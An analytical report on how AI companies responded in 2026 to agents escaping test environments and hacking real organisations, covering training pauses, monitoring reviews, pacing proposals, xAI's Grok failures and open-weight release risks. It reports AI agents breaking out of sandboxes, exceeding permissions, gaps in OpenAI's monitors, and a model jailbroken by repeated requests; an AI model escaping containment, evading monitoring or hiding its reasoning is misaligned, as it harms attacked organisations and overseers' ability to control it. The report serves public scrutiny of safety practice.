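|---|---|---|
| July and August | Stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Pause |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned training run | Delay |
| August | Improved the isolation of tests and removed some network connections | Patch |
| August | Extended monitoring to all training and tests in which its stronger models used tools | Changed method, if it lasts |
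| September | Stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Pause |
| September | Added two independent blocks against the route that the agent had used | Patch |
| September | Abandoned the model that escaped | Closest to a rollback, although customers never had the model |
| From 1 October | Trained frontier models without live internet access | Changed method, if it lasts |
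| By November | Required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage | Changed method, if it lasts |

The responses that summer were expensive, but most of them let OpenAI resume training roughly as before. OpenAI made a bigger change after the second incident, when it cut frontier training off from the live internet instead of continuing to try to decide which connections were safe.

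### How much offline training solves

Offline training counts as a changed method because it affects every frontier run, including those in which no agent has tried to escape. It also creates work, because models still need to learn how to search for information. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building "an offline world" for this purpose.

OpenAI has not promised to train its models without internet access permanently. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that the policy will continue until safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI decides when safeguards meet that standard. The policy was still in force on 18 November, seven weeks after training resumed. But if a rival's models practise on the live web and become better at using it, OpenAI will have a commercial reason to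 reconnect its own.

Cutting the connection also doesn't remove a model's tendency to get around restrictions. Employees and customers will eventually want the model to use the internet, and its own behaviour will then matter more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts this point, saying that the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, and more on alignment as a model gains wider access.

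On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines aimed at the cause. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends cleaning up training tasks that reward cheating and penalising models that exploit their test environment. It also advises developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits beyond which training cannot continue. It says the automated graders that assign rewards should not see a model's reasoning, because a model punished for what it writes there may learn to hide it.

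Some of the other recommendations directly address September's problems. An alert should be able to pause the affected run automatically, and developers should keep records that agents can't alter. But these are guidelines for reinforcement learning and don't bind OpenAI. The company calls rigorous safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits they are harder to produce for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

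The measures OpenAI announced in November include approval of each agent task and a central shutdown system. These could do more than fix past failures, because they would apply to agents that have not yet caused trouble. The shutdown system would be especially useful if it worked in conditions where September's automatic stop failed. The best evidence that it works would be regular timed drills in stopping a run, preferably with outside observers.

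OpenAI says its new requirements slow the release of models, which makes them more significant than a change that requires no sacrifice. But OpenAI itself decides whether a model has passed. Its internal safety advisers may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

### What the outside evaluators could see

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to study its AI monitoring system. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

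The two researchers found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. They also estimated that the system could monitor between about 75% and 94% of activity by internal agents using models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The system could not monitor the rest, even if no agent tried to evade it.

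These results cover the system through 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring while the researchers worked, so coverage was probably better by the time they published on 22 October. OpenAI said it had corrected all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked this.

The review was more independent than a system card, but OpenAI still controlled much of what the public learned. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, but the evaluators could have said how much they had to leave out without revealing any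 weakness. They expect future reviews to be more open.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the time training resumed, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests before safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three researchers had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

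OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with the researchers raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, adds that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Some of the dismissed researchers had set their messages to disappear.

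The researchers dispute this account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. They had also pushed for more cooperation with other companies on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Even if OpenAI had a legitimate reason to protect its designs, the way it enforced the rule could discourage other employees from disagreeing openly, and the researchers believe the dismissals have done so. If they are right, OpenAI has made itself less likely to hear warnings from its own staff. Its testers had felt able to express doubts about the flattering version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI ignored those doubts.

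OpenAI replied that it encourages such disagreement and was finalising contracts to bring outside assessors into the company. It also agreed with the researchers that developers across the industry should keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring.

### How Anthropic handled its own breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the incidents involved three models and dated back to April. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

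Anthropic therefore disclosed its earliest case at least about three months after it happened. Given the timing, OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to look for such cases, or to publish what it already knew. If so, one company's disclosure had the useful effect of exposing similar failures at a rival. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Anthropic blamed its incidents on misconfigured tests, whereas OpenAI described its agents' actions as misaligned. Both explanations can be true. A badly configured test can give a model access to real computers, and the model may mistake them for part of the exercise and attack them. That would be less worrying than a model that knowingly leaves the test, but the victim suffers the same damage. Correcting the configuration may be enough for a model that made this mistake, but not for one that looks for ways around its limits.

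Besides correcting its tests, Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. OpenAI's pauses therefore weakened its competitive position less than they would have if Anthropic, its closest rival, had continued at full speed. Nothing suggests that the companies coordinated, but each had recently been embarrassed and could see that the other was slowing down.

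Anthropic has since gone further in opening up to outsiders. In October it agreed to give METR's staff much the same access as employees to its offices, equipment and internal systems, according to Hindustan Times. It told employees to share information with them, except for a few categories such as model designs, the same kind of information OpenAI suspected its three researchers of leaking.

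## Calls to slow down and Anthropic's training delay

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Its signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers. They wanted governments to impose it if the developers did not agree to it quickly.

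No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so it had little to pause. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most tests. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

Anthropic had already delayed a release on its own. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but withheld it for more safety testing, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei had hoped to avoid starting a race, but one began anyway, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. He told TIME that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

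### What the appeals of 2026 asked for

In 2026 the calls to slow down came from inside the companies. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed shared limits for all developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, Amodei published his second essay on pacing, and OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, set out their position in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

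| Date | Who appealed to whom | What they wanted | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic to other developers | The option of slowing down together | Every rival does the same |
| July | Employees of AI companies to the US government | Government control of the pace, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" | None for the companies, since the staff thought no developer could slow down alone |
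| 12 September | Amodei to developers and governments | Embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace, and cooperation with China on safety | Anthropic accepted evaluators unconditionally, but the rest needs governments |
| 22 November | Pachocki to other developers | Common limits on how capable models may become | Developers may pass a limit once they can monitor models better |
| 30 November | Amodei to Congress | A law with outside testing and a wait before new models help to build their successors | Anthropic starts with a shorter wait of its own |
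| 30 November | Altman and Brockman to other developers | Limits that keep people in control of superintelligence | They name no threshold or date |

Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June offer as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. Anthropic's demands on governments also grew. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to publish risk reports and hire an independent evaluator. By November, Amodei wanted a government agency to be able to block dangerous models, even those used only inside a company.

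Altman had replied to Amodei's September essay that pacing did not mean stopping. He added that developers could start without waiting for a new law or an antitrust exemption, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. This removed one excuse for delay, since companies that agree to slow down may fear prosecution as a cartel.

The main worry behind these appeals is that AI now speeds up AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues accept in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

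### Setting a limit by how well models predict text

Pachocki wants to tie the common limits partly to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a geometric average probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%.

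The scores below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the probabilities follow from the formula.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answer long-standing questions in mathematics |
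| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in the score came with large changes in ability. Pachocki concedes that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. That is a good reason to be careful before reaching the next range, but it also makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) points out that he has not suggested a figure or a starting date. His example of what might justify going further is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's chain of thought.

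In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz objects that the score covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and had similar scores, because OpenAI made most of its progress in between by teaching models to reason. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025. Developers also divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so they would first have to agree on a common test.

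Mowshowitz still welcomes the figures, and OpenAI accepted a disadvantage by showing competitors how much progress it had made. Infobae found no signed agreement and no public reply from another developer by 23 November.

### What Anthropic is doing without waiting for others

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by then, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

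Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Many of the first group had worked on making models more capable, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic has also built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Before adopting a major new training method, it checks whether the method would make models harder to monitor.

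Anthropic is still holding some newer models back from general release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". But customers have continued to receive new versions of Anthropic's best products, so the hold is narrower than the headline suggests.

After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before its researchers may use the model to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security work during the wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers the wait an experiment and a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement.

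Amodei wants Congress to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as the 14-day wait. A wait that long could prevent researchers from ever using the newest model for this work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished training a better model every 48 days, a 14-day wait would leave researchers 34 days to use the newest model before the next one arrived. With a wait of 60 days or more, the next model would always arrive before the wait ended.

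Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might automate its own development. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are the middle values of wide ranges and assume that developers keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid automation.

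Lifland's model predicts that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas in smaller training runs during the delay, so the January run may start with better methods than a November run would have had. But the estimate doesn't measure security, and the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal.

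### How much six weeks costs

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because he estimates that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and rarely lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead, about a quarter of a six-month lead, and about an eighth of a 12-month lead.

Those comparisons probably exaggerate the loss, because a training run that starts six weeks late can produce a model less than six weeks late if the methods have improved. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower American progress would also slow China. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, and the models and methods they could steal would be less advanced. Anthropic's lead over them might therefore shrink by much less than six weeks.

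The delay is also small compared with the acceleration METR found. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks and worked at double its former speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still have made about 1.8 times as much progress as in a year at the old speed.

In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. More than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company therefore has good reason to fear delay, though customers could keep buying its existing models while they waited for new ones. So far its released models have not been obviously late, and any loss of sales from the training delay will come in 2027.

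Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise does not show that investors were rewarding caution. According to Tech Trenches, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus five weeks earlier. At most, the rise suggests that they did not expect the delay to do serious damage.

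### Whether outsiders can check the delay

The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic changed its schedule, but weaker evidence of why. The company told investors that it had delayed training for more than a month to protect its models from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In November Amodei gave alignment as a second main reason. Anthropic may have added the alignment work later, or Amodei may have described a security measure in broader terms.

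A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested a more ordinary explanation, that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose the delay if it were only a cover. That is plausible, but employees could also disagree about what the company would have done without the delay.

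An embedded evaluator such as METR, which already works inside the company, could settle much of this by reading the original schedule and checking how Anthropic used its computers. But the public would depend on what METR could publish. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its earlier review.

The 14-day wait is harder to check than a starting date, because somebody has to decide whether each piece of work makes models safer or more capable. Research that makes a model follow instructions better may do both. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches objects that he doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how researchers used the model. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

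### How far restraint spread

Embedded evaluators have spread furthest. Altman backed the idea in September, and Amodei notes that the voluntary White House accord signed that month recommended similar steps across the industry. This fits the expectation that rivals copy practices that are visible to recruits and journalists and don't delay a launch.

OpenAI had also delayed training that year, but in response to its own incidents. In their 30 November statement, Altman and Brockman did not promise a delay of their own. The statement sets no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement, so it would be hard to tell whether another company had accepted it.

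Both companies kept releasing powerful models. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra five days before Pachocki proposed common limits. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that made the same point about the industry's promises. Amodei and Altman had asked for a slower pace, not a halt, so the launches don't directly contradict their essays. But they do show that both companies could endorse a slower pace without having to stop selling better models.

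Other developers give them a reason to hurry. By late October the Chinese company Moonshot was offering Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. An agreement would cover the main American developers only if Google and Meta also joined. Both have had their own warnings, having reported since July that models took unplanned or forbidden actions in tests.

### Too little, or a way to shut out rivals?

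Lifland thinks the world needs many years to learn how to align superintelligence, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause and believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

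Much of their disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If developers need only another year or two to solve it, several delays of a few weeks could be a useful share of that time, but if they need ten years, even a 90-day wait before each model is far too short. Mowshowitz accepts that careful engineering solves most problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the same will be true of much more capable ones.

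Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also found a conflict between the company's business plan and its calls to slow down. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't succeed in using AI to build better AI. It therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep its waiting period short and to define safety work broadly. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The 14-day wait goes slightly further than that.

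Tech Trenches makes the opposite complaint, that talk of danger is a form of advertising. Its writer notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 coincided with product launches or fundraising, and that the November essay appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. He admits he can't prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic released models and raised money so often that year that almost any essay would have appeared near one or the other.

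Some critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that only rich companies can afford. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that he thought Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said. Even if they do, the rules they propose could still protect their own company.

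The law Amodei wants would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small companies. The critics have a point about newcomers trying to reach the frontier, who would have to pay for the same testing and evaluators as Anthropic with far less money. But the developer with the best model gives up the most by not using it for research during the waiting period, and a rival just behind could catch up.

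## Whether the lessons reach followers, open-weight developers and less cautious companies

If Anthropic or OpenAI holds back a dangerous model, people are safer only until a less careful company releases a similar one. Fast followers, developers that reproduce the leaders' capabilities within months, limit what the leaders can achieve by being careful.

A lesson can reach these companies when they copy a technique that another developer has published, when a law or industry standard requires everyone to use it, or when customers and insurers favour companies that do.

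Imitation has worked best for documents such as safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with frameworks, including xAI and Meta but no Chinese company. Writing a framework doesn't delay a launch, though, so what a company does after writing one matters more.

### What xAI changed after Grok praised Hitler

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on his social network, X. Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised for weeks to overhaul it. On 4 July 2025 he announced an improvement, according to PolitiFact. Four days later Grok posted praise of Hitler and antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI temporarily took it offline.

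In its apology, xAI blamed an update to code that runs before the language model, and said the model was not at fault. The update had been active for 16 hours, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI said it had removed that code and reorganised the whole system, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

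The problem continued. xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the incident. When people asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler joke. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the model's standing instructions and published the details (Willison, 2025), which at least let outsiders see the repair.

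Both repairs fixed only the immediate problem. Earlier that year, in February, users had discovered that somebody had manipulated Grok's answers so that it would not name Musk as a spreader of misinformation, and in May it had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. So many failures in six months suggest that the way xAI approved changes to Grok was faulty, and removing one piece of code would not correct that.

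xAI was slow to adopt lasting rules. In its *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, which applied only to models not yet in development, the company promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline, according to Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025). It then released Grok 4 without a safety report, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, six weeks after Grok's outburst.

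Under xAI's framework, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls these limits nearly meaningless. Arithmetic supports the criticism. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, somebody who tried 20 phrasings of a request would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

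xAI also made an exception to the honesty limit almost immediately. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, it argued that the model's MASK results were not a serious concern because people would use it for programming. The framework contained no such exception.

Law has had a more visible effect on xAI's written risk frameworks. In December 2025, xAI (2025) adopted the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law. Its earlier frameworks covered malicious use and loss of control, and by June 2026 xAI (2026) had added harmful manipulation, following an EU code of practice. A broader list of risks doesn't guarantee a quicker response to them. Dataconomy mentioned in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs on request, months before its sexualised images became an international scandal.

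### Meta's changing position on open models

Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg predicted that future versions would become the most advanced in the industry. He later wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to Dataconomy. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI lab, but did not publish the weights.

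Four months later, Meta partly returned to open weights. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, and promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg, in an essay published the same day, criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". Competition with Chinese developers seems to explain this reversal better than any new evidence about safety.

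Zuckerberg also argues on principle that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed" so that it empowers billions of people and not a select few, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). If one AI can break into computer systems, he would give everyone an AI to protect their own, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought anyone could control such technology when AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

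In September Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Reuters reported that Meta had postponed developers' access to Muse Spark several times and had no launch date as of 3 June, according to Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta face first tough test after layoffs*. But outsiders can't tell whether Zuckerberg was referring to those delays, or how much safety contributed to them. If his account is right, Meta chose to wait despite strong competitive pressure. Other developers could learn from the delay only if Meta told them what it had found.

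### Why nobody can withdraw an open-weight model

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT, it restored the old one for everybody in about a day. It could not have done so if people had been running copies on their own computers. Z.ai, a Chinese company, can't recall any downloaded copies of its model *GLM-5.3*. Hugging Face's page for the model shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, though some were probably repeats.

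Publishing the weights also ends monitoring, filters and bans, which depend on controlling access. A developer can still train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users with the weights can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI got it to comply by repeating the request a few times, without having to reverse the training.

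A developer that has released its model's weights has fewer ways to act on a lesson. It can publish a repaired version, but it can't roll back the original release or make anyone switch. It therefore has to find serious faults before release, and so loses much of the benefit that iterative alignment is supposed to offer.

There are good reasons to accept some of that risk. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models without sending their data to the developer, and can adapt them to particular tasks. Users also get a model that no company can change or retire, which would have suited the people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Researchers, including some at AISI, need access to weights for some safety work.

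Open models can also help defenders. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on American models stopped them from helping. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, thinks people exaggerate this advantage. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

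Giving everyone access therefore helps most where defenders can act quickly. A software company with a good security team might gain more than its attackers, but a hospital with old equipment probably wouldn't.

### Chinese developers start to hold back

In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Z.ai had reported the model's coding results, but no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

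In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that required it to build working attacks and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI may have an interest in finding fault with foreign competitors, but it also reported the model's strengths, including better resistance to hijacking than other open-weight models.

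Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It had trained the model to find security flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on a browser component, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On 14 August Z.ai said it would withhold the weights for two weeks for safety work, and gave selected security partners early access. Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos four months earlier, although Z.ai may have arrived at the approach independently.

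*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for their most powerful hacking tools, whereas Z.ai's restrictions ended after two weeks. Z.ai acknowledged that it would then lose control of how people used the model. Its model page lists more than a dozen performance results but no safety results, so outsiders can't tell what the company learned from the delay.

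By November other Chinese companies were holding back too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to attack computer systems, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. In October, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Such a ban would directly affect open-weight releases, because they are immediately available abroad.

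The threat of a law was probably one reason for these changes, but not the only one. In its data on open models, the AI research organisation Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's own service. So Alibaba kept a leading model closed more than a year before the proposal, perhaps to earn money from it. The government also has more than one motive. Charles Li, an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson, thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset to protect.

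Removing dangerous material from training may not achieve much. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot did this, but its model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking test. A model may learn much of what it needs for hacking by becoming very good at programming.

Chinese policy has left room for both openness and restriction. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping, in a July speech, called for open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. China's 2023 rules on generative AI likewise give development and security equal emphasis. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. Policy analysts had already told Shen (2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*) that tighter regulation might be imminent, and the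 export proposal partly supports their view.

On 4 December DeepSeek published its own risk framework, with restrictions on releasing the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Two months earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The framework brings DeepSeek closer to American practice, but it will mean little until a model qualifies for restriction and DeepSeek has to decide whether to impose it.

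### What customers reward

Customers have given open-weight developers little reason to be more careful. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says customers choose Chinese models largely for their price, even though independent tests have found these models much easier to misuse or hijack than American ones.

On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 1/45 as much. Hugging Face's experience also suggests that some customers with legitimate work prefer a model that refuses less. Mandatory insurance might encourage more caution, but so far it has only been proposed.

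### How much protection a four-month delay buys

The value of a leader's restraint depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up. The main 2026 estimates of that lag differ partly because they measure different abilities.

| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
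| AISI, July | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. AISI has less confidence in its result for long attacks because it used only a few simulated networks. The general gap may be larger than Epoch AI's figure suggests, because *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understated the lag by almost half compared with private ones.

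Suppose a leader finishes a model with a new hacking ability on 1 January and withholds it from the public until 1 May. When an open-weight model catches up depends on how its developer acquires the ability:

| How the follower acquires the ability | If the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| By its own research | 1 May | 1 August |
| By studying the leader's model after its public release | 1 September | 1 December |

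If followers do their own research, the delay doesn't postpone the open-weight model, but it does keep the leader's own version away from criminals until May, while chosen defenders use it to find flaws. If followers need to study the leader's public model, the delay postpones the open-weight model by the full four months. The actual postponement is probably somewhere between zero and four months, since Chinese developers do their own research but also train on the output of American models.

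How much defenders gain from the time before open-weight models catch up depends on how quickly they fix flaws and install the fixes. Suppose they need two months to find and fix the flaws, and half of the machines still at risk then install the fix each month. If an open-weight model catches up four months after defenders start, a quarter of the machines are still vulnerable. If it takes seven months, only about 3% are. The extra three months would not help a machine that nobody ever updates.

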